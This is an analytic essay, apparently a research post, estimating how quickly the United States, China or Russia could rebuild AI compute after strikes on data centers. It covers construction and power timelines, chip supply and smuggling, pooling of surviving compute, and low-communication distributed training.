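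A human expert takes years to replace, but an AI model whose weights survive an attack can resume work as soon as it has chips, with the same skills and in as many copies as the chips allow. The model can also explain old code to new staff, which makes the loss of individual people less serious. AI agents need only inference, so scattered chips are enough to run them.

I think this considerably weakens the argument from surviving researchers, but mostly for the period before new chips arrive. In 2023, a strike on data centers would have left nearly all of a program's research labor intact. In late 2026, a strike on the data centers used by a company like Anthropic could remove a large part of that labor in a day, and Claude's share will grow if it goes on to lead more of the work. The remaining people could still restart the program, but they would work more slowly until new chips arrived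 and would have to use some of the first ones to run their AI colleagues.

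## How fast can replacement data centers be built?

A state that kept its researchers and weights would still need somewhere to put new chips. The fastest builders in the United States have started running their first chips four to eight months after beginning work, but only where a usable building or power plant already stood nearby. A typical large American project takes about two years. Most of the difference comes from the wait for electricity.

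### The steps

A developer first finds land and gets permits. Contractors then clear the ground and put up the shell (the frame, walls and roof). They install cooling, wiring and racks of chips, and connect the racks into one network. The site also needs a substation, built in parallel, with transformers to lower the voltage of the incoming electricity and switchgear to direct the current or cut it off. The electricity comes from the grid or from generators on the site.

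| Step | Current duration in the United States | Can it overlap with other steps? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Site and permits | Varies widely | Only with design and early orders |
| Building shell | 9 to 11 months to the first finished roof | Yes, with all work on power |
| Grid connection | About 30 months until the first chips run | Yes, with construction |
| On-site generators | 1 to 2 years to obtain | Yes, with construction |
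| Large transformers | Over 2 years on average, up to 5 | Yes, if ordered early |
| Substation and switchgear | 12 to 18 months, with a record of 97 days | Yes, with construction |
| Cooling, wiring, racks and network | 3 to 5 months after the roof | Partly, as outdoor cooling units can go in earlier |
| Installing and testing chips | About 3 months for a large building | Partly, building by building |

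Most of the figures on power come from *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. The substation times come from *The Factory That Changed Everything* and apply to Memphis. The construction times are based on satellite images. For example, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* describes a Texas site where contractors cleared land in August 2025, began the first steel frame in January and were working on the first roof in April. Epoch AI normally assumes 150 days from a finished roof to a working building, and longer if cooling or power is late, so many of its opening dates are estimates that could be wrong by a month or two.

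The steps overlap, so adding up their durations would give far too long a total. Once a developer has a site and permits, the wait for the first chips to run is roughly the time to get power or the time to build and equip the first hall, whichever is longer. If the hall takes 16 months and the grid connection takes 30, the hall stands idle for 14 months, and building it twice as fast would not get the chips running any sooner.

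### The fastest builds

In September 2024 Elon Musk announced that xAI, now SpaceXAI, had brought 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips online in Memphis in 122 days "from start to finish" (Fortune, 2024). xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute* says others had told the company to expect 24 months. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* largely supports the 122-day claim, dating the first visible work to April 24 and the full 100,000 chips to September 2, 131 days later. xAI also says it doubled the cluster in 92 more days, but that looks less accurate, since Epoch AI dates the 200,000th chip to mid-February 2025, 168 days after the 100,000th.

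xAI didn't have to put up a shell, because it moved into a former Electrolux factory. It didn't wait for full grid power either. According to Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, mobile generators arrived in June 2024, about three months before the first cluster was running. Nvidia said that training began 19 days after the first rack arrived. So the chips themselves took less than three weeks of a four-month project, and most of the work was in preparing a place for them.

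The company's next site, Colossus 2, is a better guide to what a state might need, because it is much larger. Work began in February 2025 next to an existing building. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates that about 110,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips were running by October 19, less than eight months later. The site passed 900 megawatts (MW) in June 2026. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* had reported that the site might reach a gigawatt three months after its first 200 MW, but it took about eight months to get close.

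The table compares these two sites with other large builds in the United States and China. Megawatt figures cover power for computing equipment, not cooling. The numbers in brackets are H100-equivalents.

| Site | Work began | First large block | Later size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colossus 1, Memphis | April 2024 | 139 MW (100,000) after 4 months | 278 MW (200,000) after 10 months |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | February 2025 | 239 MW (278,000) after 8 months | 946 MW (1,112,000) after 15 months |
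| New Carlisle, Indiana | February 2024 | 398 MW (300,000) after 16 months | 910 MW (686,000) after 25 months |
| Abilene, Texas | May 2024 | 103 MW (127,000) after 16 months | 618 MW (764,000) after 27 months |
| Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia | March 2024 | 38 MW (21,000) after 15 months | 221 MW (123,000) after 20 months |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | October 2023 | 42 MW (19,000) after 20 months | 170 MW (81,000) after 34 months |

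Amazon built New Carlisle for Anthropic on land that first had to be cleared, and had nearly 400 MW running in 16 months, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*. The site needs no separate cooling plant because it cools its chips directly with outside air. Abilene, OpenAI's first Stargate site, already had a 200 MW substation, built in 2022 and expanded in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. Phillips-Robins and colleagues give Abilene's build time as 13 months rather than Epoch AI's 16, apparently because they count until the first phase had power, whereas Epoch AI counts until the first building was fully running.

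Ordinary projects are slower. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that American projects in Epoch AI's data took an average of 13 months to reach first operation if they mainly generate their own power, and 25 months if they rely on the grid. They raised these estimates to 18 and 30 months because Epoch AI may favour unusually fast projects and the queue for grid connections has grown. The midpoint is the two years given above, which excludes early planning, permits, and the further year they allow for a site to fill up.

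### Why power usually comes last

The Carnegie model estimates the lifetime value of a hypothetical 100 MW data center in ten countries. In the model, delay matters more than any other outside cost. Opening a year late costs an American site about $550 million, or 5.5% of its value, while doubling electricity prices costs $441 million. A company should therefore be willing to pay double for power if that lets it open a year sooner. The exact figures depend on uncertain forecasts of chip rents, but companies' behavior fits the result.

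A state trying to rebuild quickly probably couldn't go much faster than private companies by spending more, because the companies already pay almost any price for speed. Its main advantage would be the legal authority to move other users off the grid, suspend permit requirements, and decide who gets the next electrical transformer.

Data center buildings can be finished well before their power supply, as happened at Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio. To save time, Meta put many of its chips there in weatherproof tents. Baxtel's *Meta* cites city permits showing that work on the southern row of six tents started between April and August 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus*, these tents looked structurally complete in May 2026, but none was running because the gas plant beside them was unfinished. Four were operating by the end of August. Twelve more tents to the north also looked complete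 by then but had no working power plant, and six of those may not get one until mid-2028.

The most important way builders shorten the wait for power is by burning gas on site, which saves about a year in the Carnegie estimates. But so many companies now do this that large turbines, of 50 MW or more, take two to three years or longer to arrive, and the manufacturer GE Vernova has sold out through 2028. Smaller turbines arrive sooner. Batteries can cover short gaps in supply and sudden swings in demand, but they need another power source to charge them. Cleanview lists 168 of Tesla's large Megapack batteries at Colossus 1 by May 2025.

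Old industrial sites can save time too, because many have strong grid connections or room for generators. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* notes that a former Foxconn plant in Lordstown, Ohio, already has a substation. For Colossus 2, xAI bought a former Duke Energy power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, across the state line from Memphis. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* reports that Mississippi regulators let the company run turbines for up to 12 months without a permit. According to *The Factory That Changed Everything*, xAI also built its own substation at one of its Memphis sites in 97 days instead of waiting 12 to 18 months for the local utility.

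Even so, a lack of power delayed Colossus 2 for a while. In early September 2025 it had enough chillers for 200 MW, but the turbines were not fully connected. Mississippi did not approve 41 permanent turbines, with 1.2 gigawatts of capacity, until March 2026 (Oladimeji, 2026). xAI, which now calls itself SpaceXSI on its website, has since agreed to remove 69 temporary ones. A large grid connection came later still. Faisal (2026) reports in *SpaceX's Colossus 2 Is Plugging Into the TVA Grid* that Musk announced it on November 29, 2026, 21 months after work began and 13 months after the first chips were running, so the build would not have been unusually fast if xAI had waited for it.

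### The United States and China

China would find the electricity more easily. It generated a third as much power as the United States in 2000 and nearly two and a half times as much in 2024. Phillips-Robins and colleagues judge that it has more than enough power and land for every chip it can plausibly make. Its government can also override local opposition and speed up permits. In May 2026, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang toured data centers to promote a national computing network that relies on Chinese technology, according to Trivium China's *Ding Xuexiang tours data centers to push compute buildout* (2026).

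So far this hasn't made China's AI data centers faster to build than the best American ones. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a building at Huawei's Horinger campus takes about two years from the start of its shell to nearly full operation. The first buildings at Ulanqab took roughly a year each, but Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* projects about two years for the next group. The research firm SemiAnalysis thinks SpaceX may now be the world's fastest builder, ahead of its Chinese peers (Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2026, *Elon Is Doing It Again*).

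Chinese contractors have less reason to hurry because chips are scarce, so their build times don't show that they are slow. Only about 76% of the racks in the Horinger area are reportedly in use, which suggests that the campus is not short of buildings. China's weaker chips also offset part of its advantage in electricity. Horinger gets about 480 H100-equivalents from each megawatt and Ulanqab about 560, compared with nearly 1,200 at Colossus 2, so China needs two to two and a half times as much power to match an American cluster. After an attack, China would probably find power and buildings sooner than the United States but have more trouble filling the buildings with chips.

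### A 500-megawatt replacement in two versions

Suppose the United States wants to replace a large site that had 500 MW of computing equipment. With chips like those at Colossus 2, the new site would hold about 590,000 H100-equivalents. Cooling and other needs add around 30% to the power requirement, the average across the sites Epoch AI tracks, so the site needs about 650 MW in all, roughly a third of Memphis's peak demand.

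In the peacetime version, a company builds on empty land and waits for a grid connection. In the emergency version, the government takes over a large empty factory that already has a strong grid connection and diverts electricity to it from other users. Both versions assume that chips arrive when the site is ready and that the site is above ground, since building underground would take longer.

| Step | Peacetime | Emergency |
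| --- | --- | --- |
| Site and permits | Months 0 to 6 | First two weeks |
| Building | Months 6 to 17 for the first halls | Months 1 to 3, adapting the factory |
| Transformers | Ordered in month 6, delivered around month 32 | Taken from stock or other projects by month 3 |
| Power connection | Months 6 to 36 | Months 1 to 4 |
| Cooling and wiring | Months 17 to 22 for the first halls | Months 1 to 5 for the first part |
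| First chips installed and tested | Months 33 to 36 | Months 4 to 5 |
| First chips running | Month 36 | Month 5 |
| All 500 MW running | Month 48 | Months 9 to 13 |

The six months for the peacetime site and permits are a guess. The next 30 months follow the Carnegie estimate for a grid-powered site, and the last 12 are close to the time Abilene took to grow from 103 to 618 MW. On-site gas would cut the total from four years to about three. The best peacetime builders would also be faster. New Carlisle passed 500 MW within two years of clearing its land, not counting earlier planning.

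The emergency version starts like Colossus 1, with about 140 MW in a little over four months, plus two weeks to choose the site. The other 360 MW could then take another four to eight months at the pace of Colossus 2, which added an average of about 90 MW a month between October 2025 and June 2026, but only about half that rate until April.

This is close to a best case, because it assumes a builder as quick as the world's fastest and a government that makes no serious mistakes. If no suitable factory were free, building a shell could add most of a year. A single missing large transformer could add two years, unless engineers found a used one that fitted. Control over utilities doesn't guarantee speed either. Officials in the UAE can direct state-owned utilities to put AI first, yet a typical project there still takes about 22 months.

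The emergency version is more realistic than it first appears because a replacement data center doesn't add to overall demand on the grid. A normal new data center does, so it has to wait for new lines and power plants. If the local grid survived, a replacement built nearby could use the electricity that used to go to the destroyed site, and the government might not have to cut off anybody else.

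### Building after an attack

If the attack also damaged the grid, a replacement data center would compete with homes, hospitals and factories for the same equipment. Large transformers are custom-made, North America imports most of them, and many of the critical parts come from China. A United States at war with China might wait longer for transformers than the present two to five years. It could take them from less important sites, but the people who relied on them would lose power.

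Private funding would probably disappear as well. Many commercial insurance policies exclude armed conflict. After Iran's attacks on the Gulf in 2026, the price of war insurance there rose nineteen-fold, to $5 million for $100 million of cover, by one estimate that Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite. At that rate, insuring a 500 MW site worth about $19 billion would cost more than $900 million, if any insurer offered that much cover. The war also blocked some port traffic and made it harder to attract engineers. In the Carnegie scenarios, projects in the UAE are assumed to be delayed by six months in a short war and a year in a long one.

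A determined government could solve the financing problem by paying for the site and taking on the risk itself. It would have more trouble finding enough electricians, engineers and equipment, particularly if it had lost many sites. Replacing 10 GW would take 20 sites of 500 MW, which would compete for the same crews and transformers. However, the American data center industry can build on a very large scale. SemiAnalysis counted 3.6 GW under construction for SpaceX alone in November 2026, and thinks the company's plan for about 13 GW in 2027 is possible. Some of that construction could replace what the attack destroyed instead of adding capacity.

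The government also wouldn't need to start every replacement from scratch. A country building this fast has many half-finished data centers at any time, and those that survived would be the quickest to complete. The six tents in Ohio that may wait until 2028 for their gas plant are meant to hold about 150 MW of computing equipment. With diverted power and a supply of chips, they could be running within a few months.

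## Where would replacement chips come from?

The build times above assume that chips arrive as soon as a site is ready. This is realistic for the United States, which gets most of the world's new AI chips. China would have more trouble getting enough chips, and Russia would have much more trouble than China.

### How fast the world's stock is growing

Epoch AI estimates that the world had about 20 million H100-equivalents of AI compute at the end of 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the figure at 17.1 million, with capacity growing 3.3 times a year since 2022. According to Epoch AI, the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from about six times in 2023.

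Since the stock roughly tripled in 2025, manufacturers must have delivered about 13 million H100-equivalents that year. Assuming deliveries grow 2.5 times a year gives a rough estimate for 2026 and 2027.

| Year | Delivered during the year | Stock at the end of the year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | 13 million | 20 million |
| 2026 | 33 million | 53 million |
| 2027, if deliveries keep growing | 83 million | 137 million |
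| 2027, if deliveries stay at the 2026 level | 33 million | 87 million |

Deliveries in 2026 therefore come to more than one and a half times the entire stock at the start of the year. This follows from the growth rate. If deliveries have long grown by a factor *g* each year, next year's deliveries will equal *g* − 1 times the existing stock, which is 1.5 times when *g* is 2.5. Even if deliveries stopped growing after 2026, another year at that level would add over 60% to the stock.

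A country that lost 80% of its compute could replace it in less than eight months if it still received its usual share of a growing supply. If deliveries instead stayed at their level on the day of the attack, it would need ten or eleven months. The United States could take longer than this to find buildings and power for so many chips, which would then be its main problem.

About 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself, according to customs and production data in Epoch AI's *AI chips*. But Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, and that share had been falling. Five American companies owned 71%, some of it abroad (Epoch AI). The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips, which probably add another 3 percentage points.

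### Chips that are waiting to be installed

The fastest replacements are chips that have left the factory but are not yet running. Epoch AI counts chips when they are delivered, which may be some time before they come online. Because the stock is growing 2.5-fold a year, these waiting chips make up a large part of it. If the average wait is *L* years, their share of the total is 1 − 2.5^(−*L*), or about 7% for a wait of one month and 20% for three months.

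Many replacement chips are already at the site where they will run, so an attack on the site could destroy them too. The state could send the rest to surviving data centers. Installation can be quick if power is available, as it was at Colossus 1. Engineers may also salvage some chips from damaged buildings.

### Why spare chips are expensive to keep

A government worried about an attack could buy extra chips and store them somewhere safe. But AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). At $30,000 apiece, a reserve of one million would cost $30 billion, not counting servers and networks. The owner would also give up the income from running them, at a time when demand for AI output seems to be growing much faster than supply, as Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?*

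The reserve would also become outdated quickly. By January 2026 Nvidia's Blackwell generation had largely displaced the H100 and H200, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, and Nvidia has since begun shipping the next generation, Rubin. If a country's compute grows 2.5-fold each year, a reserve equal to 20% of that compute when the government buys it would equal 8% after one year and about 3% after two. The state would usually do better to run the extra chips at small sites far from the main clusters, where they would earn money until it needed them.

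Hoarding makes more sense for a country that expects to be cut off. By late October 2026, sellers on mainland China's unofficial market were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier (Reuters, published by AsiaOne as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026). Anyone who had stored such servers for that year would have made a large profit, even though better chips had come out since. The largest stockpiles on public record are Chinese, or just outside mainland China.

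### Why the United States comes first in the queue

A few weeks after an attack, most new chips would have to come from orders that were already in production when it happened. This would continue for months, because it takes roughly half a year to turn a blank silicon wafer into a finished server.

The United States has the strongest claim on these orders because its companies design most of the world's AI chips. Stanford HAI credits Nvidia with over 60% of total compute and Google and Amazon with much of the rest. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of these chips. In an emergency, the American government could tell the designers to serve domestic customers first, and it could refuse export licences for sales to anyone else. It already applies a similar rule on a small scale. A company that wants to export H200s to China must show that the sale will not reduce the capacity available to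 American customers (Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*).

Production of a particular chip can also rise quickly. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second. The newer chips were also more powerful, so the combined compute shipped doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents. Total chip output is harder to raise this quickly because different designs compete for the same factory capacity and memory.

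The United States could also buy from other countries. About 18% of the compute sold since 2022 went to countries other than the United States and China. If Americans bought all the new chips that these countries would otherwise get, the American supply would rise by a quarter. Allies would object strongly, and the gain would be modest compared with normal growth. Renting chips already installed abroad would be faster than shipping them to the United States.

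### What China could get

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, first tightening the rules and later partly relaxing them. On December 8, 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would allow sales of Nvidia's H200, the most powerful AI chip it had approved for China (McGuire, *China's AI Chip Deficit*). By May 2026 it had approved 10 Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are still banned.

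The Chinese government is now mainly responsible for holding back H200 imports, because it doesn't want to depend on American technology. AsiaOne reports that about 600,000 of these chips were in Hong Kong in early November, pending permission to enter the mainland. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 in the preceding months. In July, The Information reported that China might approve fewer than 200,000 in total, and that officials wanted companies to prefer Chinese chips for inference.

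The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100, so the chips in Hong Kong are equivalent to roughly 30% of all the AI compute China had at the end of 2025. They could serve as a wartime reserve, though nobody seems to have gathered them for that purpose. China could approve their import the day after an attack and have them on the mainland within days. Later legal imports would depend on the United States, which would be very unlikely to keep licensing them if it or an ally had carried out the attack.

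China's own production of AI chips is growing but still small. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that Huawei expects its AI processor revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026. But Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's 2026 output at less than 4% of Nvidia's, measured in compute. If Nvidia supplies 60% of the AI compute delivered worldwide, 4% of Nvidia's output would be about 800,000 H100-equivalents. Huawei's most powerful chip has roughly half the performance of an H100, which came out in 2022.

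The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor to feed it data quickly. Samsung and other foreign companies used to supply it to China. According to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production reportedly faces a critical shortage of high-bandwidth memory*, which summarises research by SemiAnalysis, China stockpiled 13 million stacks, 11.4 million of them from Samsung. Samsung shipped 7 million in the month between the announcement of American restrictions and their start in December 2024. The stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, which use eight stacks each.

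Huawei had also stored a large number of processors that TSMC made before the rules tightened. Stocks like these are cheaper than finished AI chips, and their owner can keep them far from any data center. But they run out, and SemiAnalysis expected in September 2025 that the memory would be gone by the end of that year and the processors within nine months. It thought CXMT, China's leading maker of ordinary memory, might produce 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for at most 300,000 Ascend 910Cs.

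Even that forecast may have been too high. Downing (2026) reports in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume by late November 2026, although Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the source. The old stock may have lasted longer than expected, or Huawei may have found a new supplier. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much memory China would have after an attack. Epoch AI thinks that without foreign memory, Huawei's output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028.

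Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total compute. The estimate combines two methods. One adds up alleged cases of chips leaving the legal supply chain, then corrects for false allegations and undetected smuggling, which gives about 530,000. The other multiplies the number of sellers in China by the amount each one sells, which gives about 700,000. The similar results are encouraging, but both methods depend on guesses about how much journalists and investigators miss. An earlier estimate by a ChinaTalk analyst was lower, at 452,000.

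A few large schemes may account for much of the smuggling. American prosecutors have accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, which Epoch AI counts as about 141,000 H100-equivalents. Trade statistics also suggest smuggling on this scale. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China (Juniewicz, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*). In *Covert Compute* (2026), a study for the research nonprofit C4ADS, Kondi also points to purchases by universities.

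Smuggling roughly tripled in 2025, to 480,000 H100-equivalents. An attack would raise prices and attract more sellers, but it would also give the United States more reason to stop them. Tavenner (2026) writes in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that American authorities have already stepped up enforcement, though chips still get through.

The table puts China's main sources together.

| Source | Size in H100-equivalents | How soon | Main obstacle |
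| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H200s in Hong Kong | 600,000, once only | Days to weeks | China's own import policy |
| Smuggling | 480,000 in 2025 | A steady flow | Enforcement |
| Huawei | Less than 800,000 in 2026 | A steady flow | Lack of memory |

China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so losing 80% of them would mean replacing about 1.6 million. That would take about nine months with the Hong Kong chips, smuggling at the 2025 rate and Huawei's full output, or at least two years with Huawei's output alone. Both estimates exclude smaller Chinese chip makers and the more than 3 million weaker Nvidia graphics cards that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have reportedly ordered, and both assume that the attack doesn't damage Huawei's suppliers. China's stock has grown since 2025, so replacing 80% of it today would take longer.

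### A state with neither

Russia can't legally buy advanced American chips and has no domestic supplier of AI chips comparable to Huawei. When Ukrainian drones struck three Yandex data centers in October 2026, the supercomputers there used Nvidia A100s, a chip released in 2020. The Council on Foreign Relations expects Russia to struggle to replace even these.

Smuggling could still work for Russia because its needs are so modest. Single orders on China's unofficial market have run to a few thousand chips, which might be enough to rebuild machines like Yandex's. But a frontier cluster needs hundreds of thousands of chips, and Russia would be bidding against Chinese companies with much more money. It could ask China for Huawei chips, though China doesn't have enough for itself. Russia would probably recover its old capacity eventually without getting any closer to the frontier.

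### If the factories or trade routes are lost too

The American advantage depends heavily on Taiwan. AI hardware has lifted Taiwan above mainland China as a supplier of American imports, according to Thailand Business News' *AI Hardware Boom Reshapes Global Trade as Taiwan Overtakes China* (2026). If a war destroyed Taiwan's chip factories, new ones would take years to build and bring to full output.

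If factories elsewhere could supply a tenth of the 2026 volume, the United States would receive about 2.4 million H100-equivalents a year instead of 24 million. If it had also lost 80% of its own stock, or about 31 million, it would need almost 13 years to replace them at that rate. In practice, it would have to wait for the factories to recover.

A blockade would do less lasting harm, because the factories would still be standing and shipments could resume soon after it ended. Chips are also light and valuable enough to send by air, so a blockade would have to stop aircraft as well as ships. Other trade routes matter less. When the war with Iran disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that a long crisis would probably not derail the growth of compute, though it could slow data center construction.

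Destroying Taiwan's factories would also hurt China, because the Nvidia chips it imports and smuggles are made there. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to shocks in semiconductor supply, but that estimate covers the whole economy, including cars, phones and machinery. In AI chips, the United States probably has more to lose, since Huawei could keep making some chips in China until it ran out of memory chips to put in them. If the attack also destroyed Chinese factories, both countries would have only the chips that survived and those still in warehouses.

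## Could the surviving computers at home be pooled?

Replacement chips may take months or years to arrive, but a state can quickly change who uses the ones it still has. Pooling means moving those chips from other work to one leading project. The United States would have plenty to move. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide at the end of 2025, assuming new chips take three months to install. If the United States had 72% of them, the same as its share of compute sold since 2022, about 11.5 million were running there. OpenAI, probably the developer with the most compute, used about 1.7 million, or 15% of the US total.

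### Who uses the chips now

The project could start with the chips it uses to serve customers, since every developer has some. The table shows how four companies divided their spending on compute, based on figures from Epoch AI and from Denain and Wu. The columns don't cover exactly the same periods.

| Company and year | Inference | Research and development | Final training runs (part of R&D) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
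| OpenAI, 2024 | 26% | 74% | 7% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | About half | Unknown |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 40% | 60% | Unknown |
| MiniMax, 2025 | 21% | 79% | 18% |
| Z.ai, 2025 | 5% | 95% | 12% |

If OpenAI had stopped serving customers in 2025, it could have roughly doubled its research compute. Anthropic would have increased its own by two thirds, and Z.ai by almost nothing. OpenAI may have less to gain now. Sacra, a research firm, reports projected inference costs of $14.1 billion for 2026, and Epoch AI puts OpenAI's planned compute spending at about $50 billion. If the two figures count the same things, inference would take less than 30% of that spending.

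Denain and Wu warn that their figures measure spending, and that chips are idle more often during experiments than during final runs. Final runs therefore probably account for a somewhat larger share of the computation than of the spending.

Most of the other chips belong to large technology companies. Google devotes about half of its AI compute to its cloud business, and Meta used about half of its own to recommend posts and advertisements, according to outside estimates from mid-2025. Universities and government laboratories also have AI chips, but far fewer.

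### How much research capacity pooling restores

Suppose an attack destroys 80% of the AI compute in the United States, and a project as large as OpenAI loses the same share of its own. Before the attack, the project used about 870,000 H100-equivalents for research, half of its 1.74 million. The last column of the table assumes that chips taken from others are half as useful to the project, because they are scattered or of the wrong type.

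| Chips used for research | H100-equivalents | Share of the old level | Share if others' chips are half as useful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half of the project's surviving chips, as before | 170,000 | 20% | 20% |
| All of its surviving chips | 350,000 | 40% | 40% |
| All of its own and a quarter of everyone else's | 840,000 | 96% | 68% |
| All of its own and half of everyone else's | 1,330,000 | 152% | 96% |

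So the project could get back to its old level of research while most other users kept at least half of what they had left. If the attack had destroyed only the project's own clusters, 9% of the other American chips would be enough.

Pooling can restore the project's research only if at least *s* × *r* of the nation's compute survives, where *s* is the share of national compute the project had and *r* is the fraction of that share it used for research. Here that is 0.15 × 0.5, or 7.5%. This minimum rises as the leading companies' share of compute grows. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together double their share of world compute in two and a half years by growing a third faster than everyone else. If *s* doubled in the same way, to 30%, at least 15% of the nation's compute would have to survive.

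Pooling also helps less if the project already had most of the country's chips before the attack. That may be true of a state making an all-out bid for superintelligence, which is when MAIM predicts rivals would attack. If the attack destroyed 80% of the project's chips, the project would have about a fifth of its compute left and few other users to take more from.

China has less compute to pool. If it had lost 80% of its compute at the end of 2025, it would have had 400,000 H100-equivalents left, less than half of what OpenAI alone was then using for research.

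### Taking the chips

The government would have to deal with only a few owners, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips from cloud companies. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to Claude through their own services, which used roughly a tenth of Anthropic's compute in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), a developer may not be able to switch such capacity to research. The cloud companies could switch it if the government ordered them to.

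In the United States, the main legal tool would be the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress has to renew periodically. It lets the president require companies to put defense contracts ahead of other work, and allocate materials, services and facilities. It also shields companies from lawsuits over other contracts they break to comply. Seizing the computers would be harder to defend legally. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not take over steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress, and the Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes. A priority contract avoids most of these legal problems because the owners keep their chips and get paid. China's National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 allows the state to requisition civilian property, with compensation.

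A bigger problem is that chips come in different types. At the end of 2025, Amazon's Trainium2 probably accounted for about half of Anthropic's data center power, with Nvidia chips and Google's TPUs making up the rest. OpenAI relied mostly on Nvidia. Engineers tune the innermost parts of their software to one kind of chip, so a project that had used only Nvidia chips would probably need weeks or months before it could train models well on another kind. AI models can now do much of the work of adapting the software, and a company that already uses three kinds of chip, as Anthropic does, would have a head start.

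Chips that used to serve customers may not be ideal for training either. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that the company trains frontier models on premium hardware and serves high-volume work on cheaper infrastructure. SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out that the cheaper infrastructure might contain the same top chips. But networks matter too, and OpenAI's *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* lists them among the things that differ between training, inference and AI agents.

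Every chip the state moved would stop doing something that people pay for. OpenAI serves about a billion users, and Sacra estimates its annualized revenue in July 2026 at $40 billion, or about $110 million a day. Its customers would lose more than that if the service stopped, since they presumably get more out of it than they pay. After a large attack, services would already be scarce, and the remaining ones would tend to be the most valuable. A government could begin by taking chips from recommendation systems and video generators, and spare whatever hospitals and the armed forces depend on. It would also have to replace the revenue that now helps pay for research.

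### Why one cluster is easier to use than twenty

In ordinary large-scale training, many groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and work on different examples. Each group calculates a gradient, a list with one number per weight that shows how to change that weight to reduce the error. The groups then exchange gradients, and all apply the average before starting the next step. Engineers call this synchronous training because no group can continue until every group has finished.

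A gradient for Reflection AI's Beam model, for example, fills about 1 TB, as much as the model's weights, and a training step took roughly three seconds. If two distant sites had trained Beam together over a 100-gigabit link, each gradient exchange would have taken 80 seconds. To finish it within one step, they would have needed about 2.6 terabits per second in each direction.

A dedicated fiber can carry that much. *A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026) calculates that a single wavelength of light on a 1,000 km fiber could carry 52 billion 16-bit numbers a second. Two sites training Beam would need just over three wavelengths, and a modern fiber carries dozens. Large companies already link their sites. Google and OpenAI trained Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5 across multiple clusters, as Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* notes. Epoch AI's *Could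 decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* argues that developers could do even very large pre-training runs by combining sites of a few hundred megawatts in different grid regions.

Breakdowns are harder to deal with. If each chip fails once a year on average, a run on 1.2 million chips has a failure every 26 seconds, and each failure can hold up all the other chips. In a simulation in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026), synchronous training at that scale did useful work only 58% of the time, even though it could drop broken chips and carry on. A state that pooled chips from many owners, connected by damaged networks and powered by an unreliable grid, would have more failures.

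### Training with fewer exchanges

DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, lets sites work alone for long stretches. Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced it in 2023. One round goes as follows:

1. Every site starts with the same weights and its own share of the training data.
2. Each site trains its copy for a fixed number of steps, *H*, without contacting the others.
3. Each site works out how far its weights have moved since the start of the round and sends that change to a coordinator.
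4. The coordinator averages the changes and uses the result to update the shared model.
5. All sites receive the updated model and begin the next round.

If θ stands for the shared weights and θₘ for the weights at site *m* after local training, the average change across *M* sites is Δ = (1/*M*) Σ(θ − θₘ). Subtracting Δ from θ would average the models. DiLoCo adds momentum, which moves the shared model further in directions that recur from round to round. In the original tests, this worked much better than simple averaging.

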